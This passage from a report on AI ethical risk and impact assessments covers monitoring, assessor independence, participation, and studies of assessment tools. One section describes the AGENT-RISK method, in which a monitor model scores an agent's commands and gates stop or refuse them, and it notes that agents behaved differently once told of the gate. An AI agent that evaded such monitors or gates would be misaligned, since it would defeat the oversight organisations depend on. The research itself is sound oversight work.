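The draft's outline lists geographical area and languages under the setting, and the hospital might have found its problem by filling in that section, before any test revealed it. The outline also includes actual effects, which matters because nobody can complete that part on launch day. Organisations should maintain the documents through design, redesign, deployment and evaluation, in line with their legal duties and their own data retention rules.

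Most of these headings describe the system and what it could do to people. Only one of the eight covers measures, and none covers whether those measures worked, although the standard's wider process includes monitoring and review. An organisation that only fills in the outline will have a good description of the system at one moment. It also needs something like the hospital's table, with a new column for each review.

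### Why the evidence is hard to get

Many deployers never see the outcomes that matter most. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A health system that leaves a patient out of its care programme may not hear from that patient again. Rao and colleagues found the same difficulty in their review of 87 papers and other works. One of those works describes the correct answers needed to check a deployed system as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

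Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. When the hospital's model flags a patient and a nurse prevents the crisis, the patient never counts as having deteriorated, so the flag looks like a false alarm. The model's miss rate also rises, because missed patients make up a larger share of the crises that still occur. To avoid this, nurses who respond to flags would have to note whether the patient was already getting worse when the nurse arrived.

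Even the evidence that someone can see is usually split between organizations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information needed into data on how companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects and incidents follow. A model's developer may have some of the data on how companies build it into products, but little on effects and incidents. The hospital knows which patients it found late, but it doesn't know what the supplier changed in version 2.2 or whether other hospitals have the same problem.

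Pooling results across hospitals would help a great deal. One hospital sees about 25 deteriorating patients from this group in six months, so 20 similar hospitals would see about 500. If the true rate of late discovery were 20 per cent, the supplier could expect about 100 late cases instead of the forecast 50, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The hospitals would only have to send counts, not patients' records.

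Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not guarantee that deployers will share data with providers, since it refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* notes that privacy law and promises to business customers can also block the sharing of activity logs. A contract between the provider and the deployer is the obvious place to settle what will be shared. For hiring software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions that the contract could address, including who maintains the monitoring plan, how the provider and the employer divide the work of analysing logs, and whether rejected candidates' appeals feed into the monitoring.

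Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six types: whether the system functions as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Reliability is comparatively easy to track, but a hospital could have perfect reliability figures while one group of patients went without help. Interaction between people and systems came up more among workshop participants than in the literature, which may mean that researchers are neglecting it. The participants also warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are plentiful.

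The NIST report catalogues what practitioners and researchers find difficult. It does not measure how common each difficulty is or test any remedy, and it leaves open who should monitor, how often, and whether the effort should depend on risk. NIST has also started work on incident response. Its slides, titled *AI incident response*, set out two planned lines of work, the first of which updates cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds gaps between existing frameworks in how they define, monitor and report incidents, and proposes a common reporting template as a starting point. An organisation that needs a record today will have to choose its own definitions and write them down.

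### Assessing an update

Participants in the NIST workshops also cited rapid vendor releases as an obstacle. An update can undo a mitigation even if nobody changes the mitigation itself. For example, the hospital's supplier might improve the model's average performance by relying more on nurses' notes, which would make it worse for patients with short notes.

It is safest to treat evidence about the old version as out of date until someone has repeated the important tests. The hospital kept the records it first used to test the model, including those of the 50 deteriorating patients who spoke little of the local language. Before installing version 2.2, it could have run the new version on those records and compared the miss rates by group. This takes little time, but the results are reliable only if the hospital has kept the test set away from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model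 to it.

Some changes can be assessed from the logs without a new test. If the hospital wanted to raise the score at which the model flags a patient, it could identify which past patients would lose their flag, provided it had recorded each flagged patient's score and not only the flag. It could not learn from the logs how nurses would behave with fewer flags to answer.

### A method for AI agents

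This problem is harder for agents, because they act in many steps and each action affects the next. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how much an organisation can learn from existing logs before it changes an agent. Their main example is an agent that runs commands on a computer while a second model, the monitor, scores each command for risk. A gate then uses the score to allow the command, stop the agent, or refuse the command and let the agent try something else.

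The assessor replays each logged episode under the proposed rule up to the first point where the new rule would act differently. The total harm after the change then has three parts:

*harm after the change = harm in episodes that the change leaves alone + harm in episodes that it stops + harm in episodes that continue differently*

The first part comes from the log. For the second, the organisation declares how it will count a stopped episode, for example as a failed task with no further harm. The third part is unknown because the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The assessor can work out the best and worst cases, or restore a copy of the computer saved at the moment of the refusal and let the agent continue.

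Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an agent issues four commands that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a limit of 0.94 would stop the agent at the third. If the second command caused the harm, the gate would act too late, but if the fourth did, the gate would prevent it. A log that records only whether the episode ended in harm can't distinguish the two cases, however many episodes it contains. In a test on 300 episodes, a log that recorded when harm occurred supported a guarantee that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4 per cent of episodes. Without the timing, the best guarantee was 15.9 per cent.

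The main experiment used a log of 7,200 episodes in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, where harm meant breaking a declared rule. The researchers assessed two gates that refuse risky commands and allow another attempt. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show, with 95 per cent confidence, that harm was at most 25 per cent and success at least 37 per cent. They fixed their predictions before seeing the live test results.

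| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate refuses a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning the refused episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in the live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, but adding the reruns led to the correct decision both times. The reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test just large enough to reach the same decisions. This comparison slightly favours the method, because the researchers worked out the size of the live test afterwards and did not count the resources used to collect the log. The simpler approach of counting every refusal as the end of the episode put gate 1's harm at 24.45 per cent, just under the limit, so anyone relying on that figure would have approved a gate that failed the live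 test.

Other tests show when old evidence stops being useful. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the new one reproduced none of the 99 logged episodes. The log therefore gave no useful evidence about the new model, and the assessor would have to start again with new runs or accept wide bounds. Telling the agent about the gate also changed its behaviour, and it gave up in 181 of 400 live episodes, more often than the replay had predicted. In another setting, a second agent took over work that a first had begun. Testing the second agent from a clean start put its harm at 17.8 per cent, but the live figure was 11.5 per cent. Runs from the saved handover state came within half a percentage point of the live figure.

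The result for new models matters most to assessors because vendors replace models often. The method saves the most work on changes to the rules around an agent, and almost none when the agent itself changes. The evidence comes from one family of open-weight models, tested in a sandbox and a simulated airline booking service, with agents that weren't trying to evade oversight. Live harm was slightly higher than predicted in all four settings where the researchers compared reruns with live tests, so an organisation close to its limit should leave a margin.

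An organisation has to decide what to log before it knows which changes it will want to make. For an agent, the log should include the model version, each proposed action, its risk score, what the gate did and when any harm occurred. It should also include saved states at the points where a stricter gate might step in.

### What to publish and how much to keep

Detailed logs can contain customers' messages, patients' details and company secrets, so publishing them would create a new ethical risk. Even a short entry can identify somebody. For example, a local reader might recognise a daughter who complained to the hospital, or one of two patients who went to intensive care at night.

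The public still needs enough information to judge whether the mitigation works. The hospital could publish the risk, the mitigation, the thresholds, whether they were met, the new rating, the decision and how to complain. It could combine small numbers over a longer period and leave out individual incidents. The regulator could see the records of those incidents, and the supplier could see the technical parts. *The Law of Stop* similarly recommends that access to operational information depend on the recipient's role.

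Security is sometimes a good reason to withhold a detail. A benefits agency that published the exact score at which its model flags a claim would help fraudsters stay below it. The agency could still publish how often the model flags honest claimants in each group, because that figure would not help anyone cheat. Avoiding embarrassment is not a good reason, and one participant in the NIST workshops observed that some organisations have incentives to hide information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them. A workable rule is to withhold a detail only if the owner of the record can name the harm that publication would cause, and to state publicly that something has been withheld.

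Most systems don't need a record as long as the hospital's. The model that predicts which wards will run out of clean sheets would need only a few lines giving the owner, the known fault, a monthly count of wards that ran out, and the count at which the manager would go back to ordering by hand. An owner, a measure with a threshold and a condition for withdrawal are worth keeping in even the shortest record, because without them nobody is responsible for noticing a failure or knows what to do about it.

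As the stakes rise, the organisation should add better evidence before adding more text. It can break results down by group, have someone check a sample of the records, save old versions and test each update before installing it. The timing of reviews should depend on how quickly evidence accumulates. The hospital can count interpreter checks every week, because 2,000 fall due in six months. Only about one patient in the group deteriorates each week, which is too few for a meaningful weekly figure for late discoveries. The hospital should therefore investigate each late case when it happens and judge the rate over six months or a year.

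## Who should carry out the assessment, and who can act on it?

The hospital executive who launched the deterioration model in March also decided in October to keep it. The executive knew the wards and had the authority to act, but withdrawing the model would have meant admitting a mistake. Choosing an assessor is difficult for the same reason, since the people who know a system best usually want it to go ahead, and people with no stake in it usually know less.

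| Assessor | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Highest | Lowest | Can change the design immediately |
| Separate unit in the same organisation | Good, if the team is open with it | Moderate, because it has the same employer | Depends on whether managers let it stop a project |
| Outside panel | Limited to what the organisation shows it | High, unless the organisation chooses and pays it | Usually advisory |
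| Regulator | Limited, but may have a legal right to documents | High, though companies can lobby it | Can order changes where the law allows |

Every assessment needs the project team's help, because only the team knows which data it discarded and which problems it worked around. But team members may keep their doubts to themselves, like the researcher working on face-swapping software who didn't want to spoil a manager's excitement.

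A separate unit sees many projects, so it can compare one team's answers with another's. For example, the City of San José in California says that its technology department has a central owner for AI governance and that the city reviews every technology purchase. Medium- and high-risk proposals need an impact assessment, and a public register lists the approved systems that affect residents. Such a unit is useful only if it can delay a purchase that a more powerful department wants.

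An outside panel can be blunter. Stanford's panel also had leverage, because researchers got no money until they had responded to it. But outside assessors are not always independent. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, warns that professional assessors would depend on the companies they assess for income, and would get more work if they had a reputation for being friendly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has a similar worry about AI audits, because the industry is taking a leading position in them. A panel is more independent if a funder or regulator chooses and pays it.

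A regulator has the most power but is often the last to hear about a project. Under the EU AI Act, it receives the results of a deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but the deployer does not need its approval.

For a low-stakes system, the team's own assessment and a colleague's check are enough. When the stakes are high, the team should still describe and test the system, but someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether the risk is acceptable. That person should also help choose which harms the team tests for.

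### How impacts drift from harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, explain why the choice of harms matters by distinguishing harms, which people suffer, from impacts, the measurements that stand in for them. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much a project would pollute a river. It does not measure the resulting harms, such as illness or inedible crops.

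An organisation needs something it can measure and compare, so it has to use some stand-in for harm. Whoever runs the assessment chooses the stand-in, and is likely to pick one that already has a well-developed metric. Metcalf and colleagues say that research on algorithms in the US has concentrated on gaps between the groups that discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability. Other harms get less attention, and the people who suffer most tend to have the least influence over which stand-in is used.

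Accountability requires an actor, who explains what a system does, and a forum, which can question the explanation and demand changes. A company that assesses itself plays both roles. It can gradually start defining for itself what the law requires, and nobody outside has the authority to object if its measurements no longer reflect the harms.

Metcalf and colleagues discuss a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in the conflict in Myanmar, which the consultancy BSR carried out using the categories of international human rights law. One impact it listed was that Facebook might not find and remove accounts used to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook removed a number of accounts linked to the army, partly because of the assessment, but it decided for itself which findings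 to act on.

The second example is a program that helped officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether somebody would report a child again if officials took no action, and whether officials would remove the child from the family if they did investigate. These outcomes stood in for abuse, but they are records of what adults and agencies do. The records omit abused children whom nobody reports, and any racial bias in past decisions becomes part of the prediction. The hospital care program used cost as a similar stand-in.

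A longer list of harms doesn't solve this problem, because somebody would have to assess the system again to check whether the list is complete, and the same question would then apply to the second assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when companies, regulators, independent investigators and affected people agree on what to measure, because none of them has enough knowledge and authority alone.

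The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, because a company that profits from a system and a family harmed by it may never agree on what to measure. The forum therefore also needs a way to decide without agreement. A more modest solution is to let outsiders challenge the measurements before the organisation collects any results, when nobody knows which measurement will make the system look good.

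### What companies do with open-ended duties

Another response is to have companies explain their choices in their own words. Selbst prefers such open-ended questions to Canada's questionnaire, which relies heavily on menus and yes-or-no answers. A form like that might show that a hiring model was trained on data from a single source, but not why the company chose that source or whether a better one existed. Fixed questions also cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. Selbst cites a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin that applied several audit frameworks to an algorithm for turning old people into food and found it fair, accountable and transparent.

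But open-ended duties also leave companies free to decide what counts as an adequate answer. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into US employment law. Discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up personnel offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Managers came to discuss discrimination in terms of litigation risk or profit. Judges eventually accepted the offices and courses as evidence that employers were obeying the law, even where these measures had done little for equality.

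Selbst argues that a company organised to sell software will tend to treat a question about justice as one about cost and legal exposure, even if nobody there is cynical. He cites privacy research that found a similar pattern, in which companies took data security more seriously than their customers' privacy because security had a clearer effect on profits.

Selbst therefore expects impact assessments to improve designs only at companies that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. He still thinks a legal duty could be worthwhile, because assessments also create a record of what designers decided and why. Regulators could use these records to write better rules. They would not need every company to cooperate, because further records would add little once enough companies had described how they chose their data and tested for bias. Regulators could protect trade secrets by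 publishing a summary of what they had learned.

One weakness of this argument is that the companies that keep honest records may not be the ones that cause the most harm, so a regulator could learn mostly about careful companies. Selbst's evidence also comes mostly from other areas of law, so his argument about AI assessments is a forecast. He accepts that it is hard to tell how many companies do more than the law requires.

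To limit evasion, Selbst wants the law to set some minimum outcomes and specify which kinds of harm count, while leaving companies room for judgement beyond that. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot dictate what an assessment should cover, but the two positions are compatible if the regulator's list is a minimum that affected people can add to. Companies may do no more than precise rules require, but that risk is worth accepting for well-understood harms, such as a medical model that misses disease in one group of patients three times as often as in others.

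### San José's camera car

Data & Society, the New York research institute where Metcalf and colleagues worked, has tried to involve affected people in practice. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes one of its pilots, in San José. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object detection could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a car and drove it through one district, and companies used the images to train software. The software was supposed to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

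Government Technology reported that city officials hoped to connect homeless people with services and housing, while advocates feared that the city would clear more encampments and impound more homes. One company's software looked for signs such as litter, lines of parked motorhomes or a coffee maker on a dashboard. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported in 2024 that the pilot correctly recognised lived-in cars only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

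The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society on an assessment with community organisations. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to penalise people rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether the system's purpose was enforcement, public safety or access to services. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelter, problems that changing the software could not fix.

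While the assessment was under way, The Guardian published a front-page article about the pilot, based on interviews and documents obtained through public records requests. The article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had but caused a much stronger public reaction. The city then shifted its goals away from lived-in vehicles and encampments and towards road safety.

Young and Kneese give the newspaper much of the credit for the change. Their judgement is more believable because it counts against their own method. The assessment may still have influenced what the city did next, since residents had already named road safety as a priority. We cannot separate the two effects because the article appeared before the assessment finished.

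It is also unclear how much changed for people living in vehicles. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* lists potholes, graffiti, parking violations and abandoned vehicles among the permitted uses. It prohibits using the data to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, but police may request stored footage. Dorsey's *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions sees positive results*, a local television report from September 2025, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city was trying to keep off its roads. The reporter may have relied on an old description. But even if the city has dropped that category, a van reported for not moving for three days may be somebody's home, and the report could still lead to its removal.

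### What participation adds and what it costs

A technical test would have shown that the San José software was bad at recognising lived-in vehicles, and one of the companies expected it to improve with thousands more images. But the residents' objection would have become more serious as the software improved, because a more accurate system could lead the city to more people's homes.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants in two other pilots also identified risks that a technical audit alone would miss. Participants in South Africa warned that a system to support survivors of gender-based violence could retraumatise them, and those in San Francisco warned that people could become dependent on wellness chatbots. Participants did not need technical expertise to question whether automation suited the problem. However, Data & Society is describing its own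 method, and participants anticipated these harms but nobody measured them.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written for city staff, shows how much work participation involves. Each community organisation needs two 90-minute sessions, the first to explain AI and the second to discuss the system. The city also has to provide an accessible room, trained interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to the organisation. Consulting six organisations would take 18 hours of meetings, plus time to recruit people and analyse what they said. That much work is reasonable for citywide cameras but excessive for a model that predicts when hospital wards will need more clean sheets.

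An earlier version of the toolkit, Data & Society's *Start Here*, recommends designing for the people most at risk, because others often benefit too. Its example is the dropped kerb. Wheelchair users are the first to notice when one is missing, but dropped kerbs also help parents with pushchairs. In other cases, people's interests conflict. A cyclist in San José who wants a clear lane may ask the city to move a van that somebody else lives in. A meeting of residents can reveal that conflict without resolving it.

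It is also hard to decide who should speak for the people affected. In San José, the assessors heard mainly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Staff at such organisations know a lot but may not share the priorities of someone who sleeps in a car. Selbst adds that community groups often lack the money and expertise to take part, and that repeated consultations exhaust people, who may doubt that their involvement makes any difference. Organisers should therefore tell participants at the start which decisions are still open, because a meeting held after the city has decided everything is only publicity.

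### What gives findings force

Young and Kneese observe that assessments rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to act. They recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers. One named person should also have to answer each serious finding in writing. The British defence ministry's rules require more senior approval for higher risks.

Somebody also needs the power to refuse, which Stanford's panel did not have. For high-stakes systems, an organisation could require approval from both the manager who wants the system and a unit that does not report to that manager. Refusing is easiest before the organisation has signed a contract, which is a good reason to follow the toolkit's advice to involve the public while officials are still defining the problem.

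Publishing an assessment lets other people put pressure on a decision-maker who does nothing. City staff told Young and Kneese that publishing the San José assessment earlier could have addressed some of the concerns in the newspaper article. Young and Kneese recommend open hearings and early publication of findings, with separate sessions for the people most at risk. They also suggest working with journalists, but acknowledge that this can damage the close relationship assessors need to get access to a system. Assessors can reduce this conflict by agreeing in writing, before they begin, what they may publish and when.

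People also need a way to complain about a system or a poor assessment of it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a framework that AI Now proposed in 2018, would let affected people challenge either. San José accepts comments on its pilot through an online form, by email and by post. These channels are adequate for a resident with a general concern about cameras, but someone living in a vehicle that the city is about to tow needs to reach an official who can stop the tow that day.

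## How well do assessors find the risks, and do tools help?

The power to refuse a system is of little use if the assessment missed the danger. Researchers judge an assessment mainly by comparing the risks it identifies with a reference list or real incidents, checking whether different assessors agree, and testing how well readers can use the result. An assessment can do well on one measure and badly on another.

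### Checking against known risks

A fair test of risk assessment has to count false alarms as well as missed risks, because an assessor who listed every imaginable harm would miss nothing but produce a useless list. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they built at IBM for both kinds of error. They had a language model rewrite 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, as plans for systems that had not yet caused harm. They also had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs, each consisting of a system and a risk that did not apply to it.

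They then compared LITMUS, which searches the web for evidence for and against each risk, with the language model GPT-OSS-120B on its own. They worded each case both as a claim that the risk applied and as a claim that it did not.

| Method and wording | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| Model alone, "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |
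| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |

With the second wording, the model alone accepted nearly half of the risks that did not apply. A team that relied on it could get a long, generic list that obscures the serious risks. LITMUS raised far fewer false alarms with that wording, but it also missed 23 real risks instead of 4, so the wording affected both methods.

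The task was easier than a real assessment, because the researchers named each risk and asked only whether it applied. Assessors of the US care program would have had to think of the risk first. Some of the "no-risk" labels are also debatable. In one pair, unfair discrimination is labeled "no-risk" for a car that changes lanes only when its sensors report safe distances and speeds, but the sensors might not detect every kind of road user equally well.

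### Checking against real incidents

Another test is whether people worry about the harms that actually happen. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for the risks that developers had listed. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The researchers compared the remaining risks with a repository of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents.

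Developers mostly wrote about technical limitations, safety and bias. The frameworks concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 per cent of the incidents. Both gave little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which account for the largest share of incidents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on how people choose to use a system. An assessor can partly make up for this by asking who would gain from misusing the system.

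Incidents are an imperfect measure, however. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures of language-model applications, warns that such collections miss incidents that organisations keep private. The harm from the care program would also have been missing, because sick patients did not know that a score had kept them out and so had nothing to report. A good assessment can also lead to the prevention of the harm it identified, leaving no incident to confirm that it was right.

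### Agreement between assessors

If two competent assessors rate the same system differently, the result depends on who did the assessment. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and were more than one step apart on only one. Many disagreements concerned controls, such as vulnerability scans, that a team had described but might not be enforcing. A one-step difference can matter a great deal. Under the British defence ministry's rules, for example, it can decide whether a project needs approval from outside the part of defence that runs it.

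Agreement was much closer in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight people practised on two examples and then answered 21 detailed questions about each threat. The researchers worked out severity ratings from these answers instead of asking participants to choose them. The ratings matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why agreement was closer, but practice and narrow questions take little enough effort to be worth trying.

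Both studies concern security, and ethical questions may leave more room for disagreement. Tirupathi and colleagues asked three experts to check 50 of LITMUS's results. Pairs of experts agreed, on average, 87 per cent of the time about whether a risk scenario fitted the system, but only 62 per cent of the time about whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the evidence as supporting or contradicting the risk.

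Assessors can also agree and still be wrong. Two people using the invented hospital's risk matrix could easily have agreed on a score of 10 for the missed patients, and both would have overlooked the threefold difference in miss rates.

### What readers can do with a report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, developed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They filled it in for a real app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, and showed the report to 8 other practitioners from the same company and 5 other compliance experts. These 13 people also read a plainer report on the same app, and rated both reports from 1 to 5 on 12 statements.

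The new report averaged 3.87 for containing the information that the EU AI Act and two other frameworks call for, and 4.10 for covering the system's parts and effects broadly. It scored higher than the plainer report on both, while readers found the two about equally easy to use. Part of this result was inevitable, because one statement was about realistic benefits and the plainer report listed none. The ratings are also opinions of a finished document, and nobody had to use it to find a risk or make a decision.

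*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), the same team's next study, came closer to real use. The team designed a card that briefly and visually summarises a system's purpose, data, risks, mitigations and benefits. They asked 235 people in the United States to write emails supporting or opposing two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person wrote one email per system, using the card for one and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

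| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

These are large differences, and members of the public with the card outscored developers with the full report. But an email scored well if it was specific, made a clear recommendation and drew on varied points about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. Those four topics are roughly the card's headings. The scorers did not judge whether the recommendation was right.

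The card and the report also covered the same risks, so the card could not help readers with a risk the assessors had missed. A card describing the US care program as a way to "find patients who need extra care" would have spread the mistake faster. Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not recommend it as a replacement for detailed reports.

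### AI in a group discussion

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether AI can help with the earlier step of thinking of the risks. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six groups discussed a chatbot companion and four discussed a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the groups had a tool, built on the language model GPT-4.1, that gave hints on request, grouped ideas and retrieved real incidents. Five outside raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored every idea.

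| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, the groups with AI produced 48 per cent more ideas in total but only 20 per cent more risks, and the biggest increase was in benefits. The raters found these groups' risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more original.

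For the kidney system, the groups with AI found only four more risks, of similar plausibility and severity, but they produced twice as many mitigations, which the raters considered slightly more effective. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI is less useful where the subject needs deep expertise.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Its suggestions were mostly about the model's limits, whereas people thought more about long-term effects and effects on society. A team that let the AI write the whole list could therefore miss some of these long-term and societal risks.

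These results are tentative because the chatbot comparison had only three groups on each side and the kidney system comparison had only two. One well-informed participant could account for much of such a small difference.

In the chatbot groups, people who had used the AI were also more confident about carrying out an assessment (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5), less anxious (1.77 against 2.47) and more comfortable recommending the chatbot (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues treat this as an improvement, which it may be if the mitigations are good. But nobody had built or tested the mitigations, and a tool that more than doubles the list of benefits could reassure people too easily.

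Several participants also had doubts about the tool. One feared that the AI had steered the group away from ideas it would otherwise have had, and another said that it was teaching people "not to think". Groups mostly used the tool when they were stuck or running out of time, and one participant said that people under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". People had found an earlier version, which gave unprompted suggestions every few minutes, intrusive and patronising.

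### Learning from past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new product with 2,034 past incidents. It compares the wording of their descriptions and features such as the technology, field of use and type of user. It then shows the five closest incidents, an imagined scenario for the new product, risk ratings and suggested mitigations. For an email marketing product, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. For the same product, a simpler search based only on wording found a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

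Twenty-one students and researchers who were familiar with AI tested RiskLens. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and rigour. One described their first judgement as "just like a gut feeling" and said the incidents had made it easier to defend.

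There was no comparison group, and nobody else rated the plans. Some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt, which was also a problem in the study of the hospital disinfection robot.

Tang and colleagues also tested the tool's choice of incidents. The language model GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice above the simpler search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 per cent). The figure was 91.4 per cent after the researchers added 13 features suggested by participants' comments, but they also changed the judging criteria, so the increase does not prove that the tool improved. GPT-4o had also produced the ratings used to train RiskLens, so the results partly reflect agreement with its own earlier ratings. The researchers' own choices matched GPT-4o's in 86 per cent of a sample of 50 comparisons, which is reassuring, but the researchers were not independent judges.

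A past incident is relevant only if its cause could also occur in the new system. One participant pointed out that a case about using data without consent might not apply to a company that had already obtained consent. But a case from another field can be useful. For a digital wallet, RiskLens retrieved an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see one another's private conversations.

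Five vivid cases can also anchor assessors, who may then look mainly for similar harms, though the study did not measure this effect. Another participant said that seeing real cases was a reason to adjust their risk scores. That is sensible if the cases reveal a danger the participant had overlooked, but a reported incident shows only that a harm can happen, not how often.

### Evidence that misleads

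AI can also make a weak judgement look well supported. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B gave on its own, and only 14 had the right author, year, place of publication and link. LITMUS avoids invented sources by searching for real ones, but real sources can also mislead. One test case was based on the house-price forecasting model whose errors led the property company Zillow to close its home-buying business. LITMUS found research on highly accurate price models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk.

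LITMUS also gives the same verdict when it finds no clear evidence as when it finds evidence against a risk. A new hazard that nobody has written about can therefore look harmless. AI companies have since released much stronger models than the ones in these studies, so the error rates may be out of date, but even a stronger model cannot retrieve evidence that nobody has recorded.

None of the studies of the template, the card, the workshops and RiskLens tested which assessors would find a fault that the researchers knew about but hadn't disclosed. None followed a system into use to learn whether a better report had made it safer, and better emails or longer lists of risks don't show that it did.

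Until someone runs such tests, assessors would do well to list the risks themselves before consulting an AI, as many workshop participants preferred to do. They can then ask it what they missed, open every source it cites, and note why they kept or dropped each suggestion.

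## Do assessments change what is built, deployed or withdrawn?

An organisation can identify a risk and leave the system unchanged, so when judging whether assessments work, it helps to count four results separately: somebody completes the assessment, the design changes, somebody refuses or stops a deployment, and people suffer less harm. The invented hospital completed its assessment and added interpreter checks to its plans. It never stopped the model, and after seven months it still couldn't tell whether patients who spoke little of the local language were safer.

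Most of the published evidence is about completed forms and changed designs. There is much less about stopped deployments, and very little about harm.

### Who completes the assessment?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied legal duty to assess AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. A bias audit is much narrower than an ethical risk assessment, since it covers only sex, race and ethnicity, but outsiders can look for the published summaries.

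For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, acting as job applicants and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The documents were hard to find because some employers put them in page footers or among unrelated legal notices. In September 2023, the trade journalist Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding five companies' results with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues had already found audits from 14 employers by early August.

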